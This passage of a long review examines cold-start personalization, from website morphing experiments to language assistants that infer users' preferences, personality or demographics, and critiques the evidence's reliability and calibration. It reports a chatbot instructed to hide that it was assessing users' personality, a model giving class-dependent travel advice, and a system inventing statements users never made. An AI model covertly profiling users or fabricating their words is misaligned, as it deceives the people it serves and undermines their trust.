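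Exploration may give an early visitor a confusing page so that later visitors can have a better one. The index also maximizes whatever the designer counts as a success, which here was a sale and may not be what served the visitor best.

### How much of the gain needs a profile

BT did not provide the resources for a large enough live test, so Hauser and colleagues simulated 80,000 visitors using the survey's estimates. A score of 1 would mean every visitor bought broadband.

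| What visitors see | Score | Gain over a random version |
|---|---|---|
| A version chosen at random | 0.3205 | – |
| The best single version | 0.3625 | 13.1% |
| Matched after ten clicks, existing site | 0.3646 | 13.8% |
| Matched after ten clicks, planned site | 0.3844 | 19.9% |
| Matched after 50 clicks, planned site | 0.3865 | 20.6% |
| Matched with perfect knowledge of style | 0.3879 | 21.0% |
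| Matched with perfect knowledge of style and of what sells | 0.3984 | 24.3% |

The paper's main result is a 19.9 per cent gain, and Urban and colleagues told managers that sales intentions could rise by 20 per cent after the site changed to match each person's style. About two-thirds of that gain comes from finding the best single version, which requires the outer loop but no user profiles. Matching after ten clicks increases sales by 6 per cent over the best single version, and even perfect knowledge of everyone's style would increase them by only 7 per cent.

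Those figures also come from a simulation of a hypothetical site. On the experimental site, the links within each version were too similar to reveal much about style, so the researchers invented pages with more distinct choices and assumed that visitors' clicks would differ more sharply. When they repeated the simulation with the click preferences they had measured, matching scored 0.3646, 0.6 per cent better than the best single version. They estimated that inferring style from clicks would then be worth $2.6 million a year to BT, compared with $52.3 million for finding the best single version.

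They do point out that with unlimited visitors the existing site could have done nearly as well as the planned one, because it would eventually have learned almost perfectly which version sold to which segment. That is a fair argument for patience on a very busy site, as long as the pages, products and customers' tastes stay the same while it learns.

Two features of the simulation probably make matching look more effective than it is. The first is that the simulated visitors clicked according to the same model that the site used to interpret them, which made them easier to classify than real visitors would be. Their clicks were independent by construction, so the simulation could not reveal the overconfidence described above. After ten clicks on the planned site, the median posterior probability was 90 per cent, though for four of the 16 segments it stayed between 39 and 59 per cent.

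The second is the size of the survey. Dividing 835 people among 128 combinations leaves fewer than seven in each. Even if every version sold equally well to every segment, estimates from so few people would differ by chance, and a simulation that treated them as true would show a benefit from matching. Hauser and colleagues smoothed the estimates with a regression, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also measured stated intentions to buy, because market research rules barred them from selling anything to respondents.

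Waiting for ten clicks also has a drawback, because many real visitors would leave before then and the rest would see the matched version only for the remainder of their visit. Survey respondents made more than ten clicks on average, but they were paid and encouraged to spend at least five minutes on the site. The site changed at most once per visitor, partly because repeated changes might confuse people.

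### The CNET field test

Two years later, *Morphing Banner Advertising* (Urban, Liberali and colleagues, 2014) reported a live test that used advertisements instead of whole websites. The researchers worked with CNET, a technology review site, and surveyed 1,292 of its users. They sorted these users into four segments by whether they were impulsive or deliberative, and analytic or holistic. The two scales had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.66, higher than most of BT's. CNET's agency then designed eight banners for refurbished smartphones, five square and three running across the top of the page.

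For a month in 2011, the researchers randomly assigned visitors to see either matched banners or banners picked at random. Both groups saw test banners only after making five clicks on the tracked parts of the site, over one or more visits. This gave the algorithm time to estimate their style, but the test therefore excluded visitors' first few clicks and anyone who looked at a page or two and never came back.

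116,168 people saw 451,524 banners. On pages about smartphones, people clicked on 0.307 per cent of the matched banners and 0.168 per cent of the random ones, an increase of 83 per cent. When measured per person instead of per banner, the increase was 97 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant, but they were based on few clicks, roughly 126 in the matched group and 30 in the control group.

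On all other pages, matching produced no significant gain, and the matched banners got 6 per cent fewer clicks per banner and 27 per cent fewer per person. Urban and colleagues cite persuasion research which found that a message's quality matters more when people care about the subject. That could explain the difference between the pages. But 87 per cent of the banners appeared on these other pages, and across all pages people clicked on 0.17 per cent of the matched banners and 0.16 per cent of the random ones. Per person, the matched group's rate was slightly lower (0.173 per cent against 0.177).

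The larger problem for anyone interested in profiles is that the control group saw banners picked at random, while the algorithm was learning both which banners were good and which suited each user. A site that found the best banner and showed it to everyone would also have beaten that control, so the test cannot separate the benefit of matching banners to users from the benefit of dropping bad ones.

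The same top-of-page banner was best for all four segments, so any gain from showing it more often did not require knowing a user's thinking style. The algorithm showed it between 46 and 76 per cent of the time, depending on the segment, compared with the third of the time expected by chance.

The square banners did show differences between segments. By the algorithm's final estimates, showing everyone the square banner with the best average would have drawn about 14 per cent more clicks than picking at random, and showing each segment its own best banner about 22 per cent more. That split is close to the one in the BT simulation. But the algorithm was far from matching each segment to its best banner. It showed impulsive, analytic people the banner with the lowest estimated click rate for their segment more often than any other banner, and half the time it showed deliberative, holistic people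 a banner that ranked fourth out of five for them. Weighting the estimated click rates by how often each segment saw each banner gives an average about the same as random choice.

The algorithm learns very slowly when only one or two banners in a thousand get a click, and Urban and colleagues believe it was still improving after 82,000 people. A clearer test would add a third group, for which the same algorithm looks for the best banner without using any profile. The difference between that group and the matched one would measure the value of knowing how people think.

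### The Chevrolet experiment

Clicks on an advertisement are a narrow measure of success, so the same paper reports a second experiment, with 588 people who planned to buy a car. This experiment did not use clicks to infer how people think. Participants first rated a set of Chevrolet banners. Two weeks later, they answered 29 questions about how they think. After another two and a half weeks, they spent at least five minutes on a mock car-review website where the banners appeared.

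The 421 people in the test group saw the two banners their segment had rated most highly. The 167 in the control group saw the banners Chevrolet was using at the time. In the test group, 15.9 per cent clicked on a banner and 42.8 per cent said they would consider a Chevrolet, compared with 9.6 per cent and 32.9 per cent in the control group. The test group also rated their likelihood of buying one higher, at 3.28 on a five-point scale against 3.05.

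These are better outcomes than clicks alone, but the two groups saw different advertisements, so the new banners may have worked better for everyone. Urban and colleagues reply that participants had rated Chevrolet's existing banners higher on average than the new ones (3.70 out of 5, against 3.36), and higher even than the two best new ones. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because participants rated qualities such as believability and relevance, and a banner can score well on those without attracting clicks.

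The test banners, unlike the control banners, also matched how close each person was to buying. Someone who planned to buy within three months might see a link to nearby dealers. That link is useful to both rational and intuitive thinkers, so matching by buying stage could account for much of the difference. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have had to show both groups new banners matched to their buying stage, and match the banners to thinking style for only one group.

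It is also doubtful that the 29 questions measured a lasting style. Many were statements about a particular task, such as "I used my gut feelings" and "I ignored the images". A person might agree with these after choosing a car but not after choosing a pension. Urban and colleagues leave open whether the styles relevant to websites belong to the person or change with the situation.

### Later versions of the method

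The original method waited for a fixed number of clicks and ignored the chance that a visitor would leave first or dislike the change. In *Website morphing 2.0*, Hauser, Liberali and Urban (2014) accounted for both when calculating the best time to change the site for each visitor. An earlier change gives the visitor more time with the better version, but there is less evidence about which version that is. They tried the new method on synthetic data and on a Japanese bank's site for card loans. Urban and colleagues describe the results of an early field trial of the new method as suggestive but not significant, because the sample was small.

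In a more recent version, *Morphing for Consumer Dynamics* (Liberali and Ferecatu, 2022), the site estimates at each click how close a visitor is to an action such as buying or donating, rather than the visitor's cognitive style. The method allows for this to change quickly during a visit. It uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the visitor as moving between states that the site cannot see directly. Hauser and colleagues had decided against such models in 2009, partly because they assumed cognitive style was permanent and partly because the models took more than a day to compute. The site can also misjudge how close a visitor is to buying, but it can correct that estimate over the next few clicks.

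## Inferring preferences from the first turns of a conversation

An assistant can ask users what they want, whereas a website has to infer it from their clicks. The assistant can also offer two answers and learn from the user's choice, or infer preferences from the user's messages without asking. Answering a short question takes the user seconds, and comparing two answers means reading both. Inference from messages takes the user no effort unless it goes wrong.

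### When asking makes the answer worse

An assistant that asks about a user's preferences has to pick the right question and use the answer well. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *PrefDisco*. They took problems from ten existing tests, in subjects from competition mathematics to social situations, and used language models to invent 100 people with different personalities and expertise. Each person had hidden preferences, some more important than others, about how an assistant should explain each problem, such as how much jargon to use. A language model then played the person, answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing.

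The researchers had 21 models answer in three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after up to five turns of questions, and with the full list of preferences. A language model graded how well each answer matched the preferences, and the researchers put the results on a common scale:

score = 100 × (match after asking − match of generic answer) / (match with full list − match of generic answer)

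A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as knowing everything, and a negative score means that the user would have been better off with the generic answer. The score was negative for 61 of the 210 model-test pairings, or 29 per cent. Each pairing averages many conversations, so the 29 per cent is not the share of conversations that went wrong, although people sometimes quote it that way.

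One reason is that the models asked too few questions, fewer than 1.5 on average. A model that has learned only one fact about a user may rewrite the whole answer around it and spoil parts that already suited them. For example, if a user says they are new to statistics, the model might remove a formula they needed.

Asking more questions does not reliably help a model match a user's preferences. Models that asked more questions tended to match preferences better (correlation 0.445), but when Li and colleagues required models to ask a fixed number, extra questions helped in social reasoning and hurt in mathematics and science. Some models also asked better questions than others, and each additional question improved the match about four times as much for Google's Gemini models as for Anthropic's Claude models.

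Personalizing also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2 per cent of problems with no information about the user and 60.1 per cent after asking questions. When given the full list of preferences without having to ask, they solved 61.8 per cent, so about two-thirds of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences. Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of methods, which don't work when a user wants, say, a solution without calculus. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

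### How CAPE chooses a question

Bose and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PrefDisco, argue that an assistant needs to know which preferences go together. For example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so one answer from a user can reveal more than one preference. Their system, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), learns these correlations in advance from complete profiles, which record what each person wants on every criterion.

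CAPE uses a hidden variable, z, to represent what is unknown about a new user. In the version that is easiest to follow, z is the type of user. The complete profiles show how common each type is and how often users of that type have each preference. When the user answers a question, CAPE updates the probability of each type using the same rule that the BT site applied to clicks. It then predicts the remaining preferences by averaging over the types, weighted by their new probabilities. After five questions, it passes the whole predicted profile, including preferences it never asked about, to a language model that writes the response.

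To choose a question, CAPE can estimate how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about z. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely types and 0 when the system is certain. The information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

I = H(z) − Σ P(answer) × H(z | answer)

Suppose that half the people who ask about back pain are technical users and half want plain language. The assistant can ask whether the user wants anatomical terms or whether they want numbered steps. These are the shares who would say yes, all invented:

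| | Technical users | Plain-language users |
|---|---|---|
| Want anatomical terms | 90% | 10% |
| Want numbered steps | 40% | 60% |

Half of all users would say yes to each question, so the assistant is equally unsure of both answers. A yes to the question about anatomical terms raises the probability of a technical user from 50 to 90 per cent, and a no lowers it to 10. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The question about steps moves the probability only to 40 or 60 per cent, a gain of 0.03 bits, so the assistant asks about anatomical terms.

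If the user says yes, the probability that they want numbered steps falls from 50 to 42 per cent, even though the assistant hasn't asked about steps. Asking about them now would gain only 0.01 bits. CAPE would still continue to its fifth question, but a system could use the expected gain to decide when to stop.

Information gain about a user's type doesn't count the value of learning the preference being asked about. For example, asking about numbered steps reveals little about the user's type, but the reply would settle whether to use them, which the user may care about more than anything else. The version of CAPE that Bose and colleagues tested has the same problem, because it replaces the types with a linear regression and measures the gain as the fall in uncertainty about the other preferences. For some subjects, they could instead have CAPE ask about whichever preference was most uncertain,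 if that worked better in trials.

### What five questions add

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of PrefDisco's subjects, again with simulated users. Each user cared about only two to four criteria on average, out of the 15 that CAPE could ask about, so most questions chosen at random would be wasted. The scores use the PrefDisco scale and average the four subjects:

| Method | Questions | Score |
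|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | 0 | 0 |
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |
| Full list of preferences | – | 100 |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Here the reward was a single score for the final answer, which gave the system no information about which of its five questions had helped. With 20 criteria, there are almost 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. The system tended to settle on a fixed list, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same questions.

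For example, two simulated users asked why someone might walk to work. One strongly wanted a conversational tone and the other strongly disliked it. The reinforcement learning system went on to ask both users about academic citations, which neither cared about. CAPE asked the first about humour and the second about formal definitions, and found all three of each user's preferences. The reinforcement learning system found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

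The comparison with the average user matters more to a designer. Giving everyone what the average user wants, without asking anything, scored 75.5, which is better than reinforcement learning and only 5.3 points below CAPE. In the BT simulation, too, most of the gain came from learning what people in general respond to. Averages are also easier to collect than complete profiles, because a survey can ask each person about just a few criteria.

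Most of CAPE's advantage over the average came from the correlations. When the researchers removed them, asking five questions barely improved on the average. With them, questions chosen at random closed 21 per cent of the remaining gap, and carefully chosen ones closed 24 per cent. Choosing well therefore saved about one question per user. That helps if people lose patience quickly, but a team with limited time should work on the profiles first.

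### Learning from choices between answers

Many people can't describe the explanation they want but recognize it when they see it. In *T-POP* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues describe a system that writes two answers to each request and learns from which one the user picks. The first answer is the system's best guess at what the user will like. In the second, the system also explores by favouring wording whose appeal is still uncertain.

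A small neural network gives each answer a score, r, and the system assumes that the scores predict the user's choice:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B score equally, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen; if A scores one point higher, it has a 73 per cent chance. After each choice, the system adjusts the network so that its scores fit all the choices so far. To steer the language model as it writes, the system adds the network's score to the probability of each candidate word or part of a word at each step, then picks the candidate with the highest total. The language model never changes, so a new user doesn't have to wait for it to be retrained.

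The answers improved steeply over the first 20 choices and were best after 40 to 60. By the 20th choice, a user has seen 40 answers, so this method is too slow to shape a first impression.

Each simulated user had one preference, for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. GPT-4o, which also simulated the users, judged that T-POP's answers matched the preference better than the unadapted model's 94.2 per cent of the time. Adding the preference to the prompt beat the unadapted model about 89 per cent of the time, and did as well as T-POP for concise answers, at about 88 per cent. T-POP had a clearer lead on scores from a separate grading model. Its natural use is for preferences that people can't put into words, but real users can express any of these four in one word, so they are a poor test of that use.

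Real users also choose carelessly, so Qu and colleagues imitated this by reversing some of the choices at random. With 30 per cent reversed, the grading model's score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but the score was still 0.610 with half the choices reversed, when the feedback is no more informative than coin tosses. An untrained network scored 0.451, so more than three-quarters of the improvement remained, and much of it may have little to do with what the user chose.

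### Reading the user silently

An assistant that infers preferences without asking depends on what users happen to reveal. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalAgent, a system that updates a profile of the user after each message. For each new request, it checks whether the profile covers the relevant preferences and asks the user only if it doesn't. Its accuracy was 87.5 per cent on ordinary test conversations, but 68.4 per cent on conversations that did not reveal enough to answer the request. The same language model without PersonalAgent's training scored 70.8 and 34.7 per cent.

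PersonalAgent writes down its profile of the user, but a language model might also form a hidden impression of the user without being asked to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an impression inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

As a model like this reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, with 5,120 at each position in each layer of the network. Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the education level of this user is" to the end of a conversation and recorded the numbers at the last position. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, t, into a probability:

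P(college-educated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Training the weights takes many conversations with users whose education is known. The researchers had no such conversations with real users, so they had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, which produced 13,900 conversations. The probes classified these traits correctly 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations not used in training.

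Chen and colleagues also changed the model's answers by pushing the numbers in a chosen direction. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed the numbers towards "low socioeconomic status", it answered that there were no direct flights.

They then built a dashboard that displayed the four guesses beside the chat and let people correct them. Nineteen people used it while planning a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise routine. Most liked it, and their wish to see the guesses averaged 6.1 out of 7. Many pretended to be somebody else. One man set his status to low and his ten-day Maldives itinerary shrank to eight days, and three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Five were uncomfortable with the system guessing about them, and seven worried about privacy. One participant said that if the guesses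 were always there, she would rather see and adjust them than have them hidden.

After six turns, the model's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). Some participants were surprised at how much the model had inferred. But all 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so guessing that everyone was a college-educated woman between 18 and 64 would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time.

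Later work has weakened the claim that the probes had found the model's own picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that simply counting the words in the conversation predicted the traits about as well as the probes did. The probes might have picked up information that was already in the text, and anyone with that text could guess the same traits without access to the model. Garg's result doesn't rule out an internal picture, though, and the Hawaii answer suggests that something inside the model does link class to advice.

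The role-played conversations were probably easy to classify, too, because language models tend to signal a user's group through stereotyped interests, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández note in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). Real people reveal less about themselves. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a far more capable model than Chen's, to guess people's traits from about 7,500 real conversations. For education, its accuracy, measured by micro-averaged F1, was 33.0, while always guessing the most common level would have scored 59.7. It did better than always guessing the most common value on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than chance.

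An early message can change later answers without revealing who the user is. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions to the end of real conversations, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. The recommended salary varied by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another, but by no more than $571 between demographic groups. It was higher after talk of luxury travel and lower after talk of budgets or job hunting. Someone who has just helped a rich friend plan a holiday could therefore get different salary advice, and they would find nothing to correct in a dashboard of inferred traits.

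### What simulated users leave out

PrefDisco, CAPE and T-POP all rely on language models to simulate users, which is cheap and repeatable and can work reasonably well. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 real conversations in which people used an assistant to solve a mathematics problem or write a document, then had language models re-enact them. Without a profile of the person, the simulated mathematics students were too polite and wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for the real ones. Adding a profile made the simulators behave more naturally. It also raised the rank correlation between human ratings of the assistants and ratings based on the simulated conversations, from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

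Those correlations are good enough for a rough ranking of assistants. They are weaker evidence about cold starts, because Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then re-enacted. The researchers also calculated the correlations from group averages, which hide differences between individuals. Two people who had used the same assistant on the same mathematics problem rated it differently 85 per cent of the time.

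Newer studies find that simulators still have trouble imitating specific people. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) scored how closely simulators reproduced real users' behaviour. Simulators given ordinary descriptions of the users averaged 3.41 out of 10. The average rose to 6.10 after ten rounds of comparing the simulation with the original and rewriting the description. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African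 American Vernacular English and Indian English.

CAPE's simulated users never tired of questions or contradicted themselves. Bose and colleagues also tried more talkative simulated users, and the reinforcement learning system began to refer to earlier statements that the user had never made. The simulated users accepted these inventions, which few real people would do.

A further problem is that language models invented the people in PrefDisco and decided which preferences each one had. Li and colleagues compared some of the decisions about which preferences were relevant with the majority view of three human annotators and report 61.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would have scored 50. CAPE learned its correlations from these invented profiles, and Bose and colleagues tested it on more of them, so it may have learned which preferences language models expect to go together. Real people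 can want both formal definitions and jokes. If their preferences are less strongly correlated than the invented ones, each reply will reveal less about their other preferences, and CAPE's lead of 5.3 points over the average could shrink or disappear.

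## Checking whether the profile is accurate

Researchers can compare what a system infers about simulated users with the preferences they gave those users, but designers have to find other ways to check inferences about real users. Repeatability means the system gives the same score when given the same input again. Validity means the score agrees with an independent measure of the same thing, such as a questionnaire or a test. Calibration means the system's confidence matches how often it is right, so guesses made with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time.

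Repeatability is the easiest of these to test. It is also the easiest to fake, because a program that labels every user "analytic" gives perfectly repeatable results without distinguishing one user from another.

### Scoring the same call four times

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested the repeatability of AI scoring on 15 call-centre conversations, divided into 552 short segments. The researchers, from the telecoms company Orange, had GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash score every segment four times, using the same recordings, transcripts and instructions each time. The 213 metrics ranged from word counts to emotional tone.

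They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between segments, with the rest coming from differences between runs. For a single run, the formula is

ICC(3,1) = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)

MS_B measures how much the segments' average scores differ, MS_W measures how much repeated scores of the same segment differ, and k is the number of runs. If MS_B is 50, MS_W is 10 and k is 4, the result is 40/80, or 0.5, which means half the variation is noise from the model.

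Krzemińska and colleagues called a metric excellent if it scored at least 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 126 excellent metrics, GPT-4o audio had 88 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 46. Only 31 of the 213 metrics (15 per cent) were excellent in all three models, while 26 scored below 0.5 in all three.

The figure of 31 is a little too strict for anyone who uses only one model and never changes it. But companies change models, and an upgrade can make a metric worse. Of 12 metrics meant for personalization, such as a user's habits of speech, 11 were excellent in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only four were excellent in its successor. A designer would have to repeat the test after every upgrade.

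At least 17 of the 31 metrics were lengths or counts, such as the number of words, turns or questions. Ordinary software can calculate these exactly, so a language model adds little. Only nine metrics had nearly the same values across the three models that gave repeatable results.

### The cognitive-style metrics

The study included 23 metrics of cognitive style. Fourteen were excellent in GPT-4o audio and 14 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none were in Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the best reached 0.74, so none of them can be among the 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no result for the other nine, possibly because the researchers left out metrics on which a model gave almost every segment the same score.

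These metrics also don't closely match what most people mean by a thinking style. They measure sentence length, jargon, the share of abstract words and similar features, which Krzemińska and colleagues treat as digital equivalents of traits such as need for cognition. A caller who reads out an error message will use a lot of jargon, whether or not they enjoy thinking hard.

One metric was a readability score, calculated from word and sentence lengths with a standard formula. The formula always gives the same result for the same text, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had an intraclass correlation of just 0.26.

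Krzemińska and colleagues did not test validity, partly because they doubt that human judgements of such states provide a stable reference. This doubt is reasonable for "engagement" or "empathy". A designer can still test whether acting on a score helps users, even if people disagree about what the score means.

### Why averages can work when individual scores don't

Suppose a model's scores for one user vary between runs by about 10 points either way on a 100-point scale. A score of 60 could easily belong to someone whose usual score is 45 or 75. But if the company averages the scores of 400 users, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about half a point in the average. The company could learn that customers with billing problems sound more frustrated than customers with broken routers, without knowing how frustrated any one caller is.

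This is why Krzemińska and colleagues would still use unstable metrics to study past conversations, but not to adapt to a caller in real time. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) takes a similar position. It infers personality profiles from public logs of chatbot conversations, reports only group results, and warns against treating a profile as a reliable assessment of one person.

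A system can also average several runs on the same person. In the example with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, averaging four runs raises it to 0.8. In the Orange study, averaging raised the number of metrics that were excellent in all three models from 31 to 89. But averaging four runs takes four times the computation and removes only random error. If a model consistently mistakes a regional accent for irritation, averaging will preserve the mistake and make it look more certain.

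### Repeatable scores that don't match the person

The most direct evidence on validity concerns personality, which psychologists measure with established questionnaires, usually covering the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants also rated themselves on a ten-question personality test.

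When GPT-4.1-Mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, its scores were consistent, with intraclass correlations from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits. But its scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of themselves. The highest correlation, out of a possible 1, was 0.25 for conscientiousness, the trait with perfect repeatability.

The models' ratings also agreed with each other (0.54 to 0.76) far more than they agreed with the people's. The models may associate the same ways of talking with conscientiousness, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

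The low correlation is partly due to the questionnaire, since two questions per trait make a rough measure. If its reliability were 0.6, even a perfect reading of someone's personality would correlate with it at only 0.77, the square root of 0.6. The correlation of 0.25 is still far below that.

Early guesses are even less accurate. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, tested a model on only the first 100 words. Most of the correlations fell below 0.06, and the one for extraversion was negative. With 1,000 words, the highest correlation was about 0.22, and using the full interviews, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, did not improve on that. The real mathematics students in SimulatorArena would take about six messages to write 100 words.

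### How the conversation changes the accuracy

The chatbot's questions greatly affect how accurate the profile is. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans send 15 messages each to a chatbot built on GPT-4, then take a 60-question personality test. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that was trying to assess their personality, one that was trying to get to know them, or a plain "helpful assistant". GPT-4 then scored each transcript for personality.

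| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 | 57% |
| Act as a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 | 54% |

The last column converts the average correlation into the chance of correctly placing a person in the upper or lower half on a trait, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. So 15 messages to an ordinary assistant revealed almost nothing usable about a typical trait, while conversations with a chatbot that steered towards personality revealed noticeably more.

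People found the assessing chatbot as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting to know them, and they liked the plain assistant least. But the assessing chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing. People who knew a chatbot was assessing them might enjoy the conversation less or present themselves differently.

Other studies also find some signal of personality when people talk about themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a system trained on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts, whose scores correlated with personality at 0.37 on average. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues report in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* that scores from seven commercial models converged with self-reports when people recorded their stream of thought or kept a video diary, though few people use an assistant for either purpose.

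For ordinary use, the best test uses real chat history. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained small language models to sort the users into three levels of each trait. The models beat the baseline in several cases, but not all. For extraversion, the relative gain was 44 per cent in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were right a third of the time, a gain of that size would make the model right 48 per cent of the time.

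Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the highest accuracy was 61 per cent. This was the best result across many combinations of trait and topic, so a typical one would be lower. Desmarais also reports that the models did best with long histories, which a new user doesn't have, and had difficulty predicting conscientiousness. Zhu and colleagues' models predicted that trait best from interviews, so a designer can't assume that a result from one kind of conversation will hold for another.

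These studies used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models may pick up more, but they can't recover information the user never gave. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the newer GPT-5-Mini did not beat GPT-4.1-Mini's best result.

A user's feeling that the assistant "gets" them is a weak check on the profile, because language models can copy the style of a conversation without a profile of the user. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025, *Do language models accommodate their users?*) had 16 models take over one side of existing human dialogues. In 62.5 per cent of the comparisons, the models matched the length of the previous message significantly more closely than the original human speaker had. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less, but a user who writes tersely and gets a terse reply may still think the assistant understands them when it has only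 copied their style.

### When most of the flagged users are mistakes

Even a fairly accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it picks out if the trait is rare. Suppose 10 per cent of users want guiding questions, and a detector is right 80 per cent of the time both for them and for everyone else. Out of 1,000 users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want guiding questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
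| Don't want them | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 people the detector flags, only 80 (31 per cent) want guiding questions. The detector's error rate is low, but it wrongly flags many people because those who don't want the questions outnumber those who do by nine to one. It classifies 800 users correctly, which is fewer than the 900 that a system would get right by never offering guiding questions.

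The detector's flag is still informative, since a flagged user is three times as likely as the average user to want guiding questions. Whether 31 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The detector would have to be right 90 per cent of the time for both groups before half the flagged users wanted the questions, and about 97 per cent of the time before 80 per cent of them did.

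A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability from 31 to 64 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Two short messages sent in the same rush would not be independent.

A team can easily miss this problem during development. It might test its detector on 500 people who want guiding questions and 500 who don't, because equal groups are convenient. In that test, 80 per cent of the people flagged want guiding questions, so the team sets the system to report 80 per cent confidence. When the same detector runs on the real mix of users after launch, 31 per cent of the people it flags want them.

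A designer can check calibration by collecting the guesses a system made with about 80 per cent confidence and finding out how many were right. This takes many guesses, because with only 25, a perfectly calibrated system could easily be right anywhere from 64 to 96 per cent of the time. With 400, the range narrows to between 76 and 84 per cent.

Good calibration doesn't make a system useful, either. If 10 per cent of users want guiding questions, a system that gives every user a 10 per cent chance of wanting them is perfectly calibrated, but it treats everyone the same.

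A designer can report a score on a scale as a range. The personality scorer in *AI YOU Town* (2026), a system for making a "digital twin" of a person, includes a step called conformal calibration. In its simplest form, this means scoring people whose true scores are known and finding the margin of error that covers, say, 80 per cent of them. If that margin is 0.2, the system reports a new score of 0.6 as 0.4 to 0.8. The method works only if new users resemble the people in the test, and even then the 80 per cent is an average across all users. The range could contain the true score 90 per cent of the time for three-quarters of users and only 50 per cent of the time for the rest.

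### Guessing from the user's group

Those differences matter most when a system guesses which social group a user belongs to and fills in the rest from a stereotype, much as Grundy did with John Greene. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots do this with race. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities and on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some requests stated the user's race, some only implied it through a dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities, and the rest did neither.

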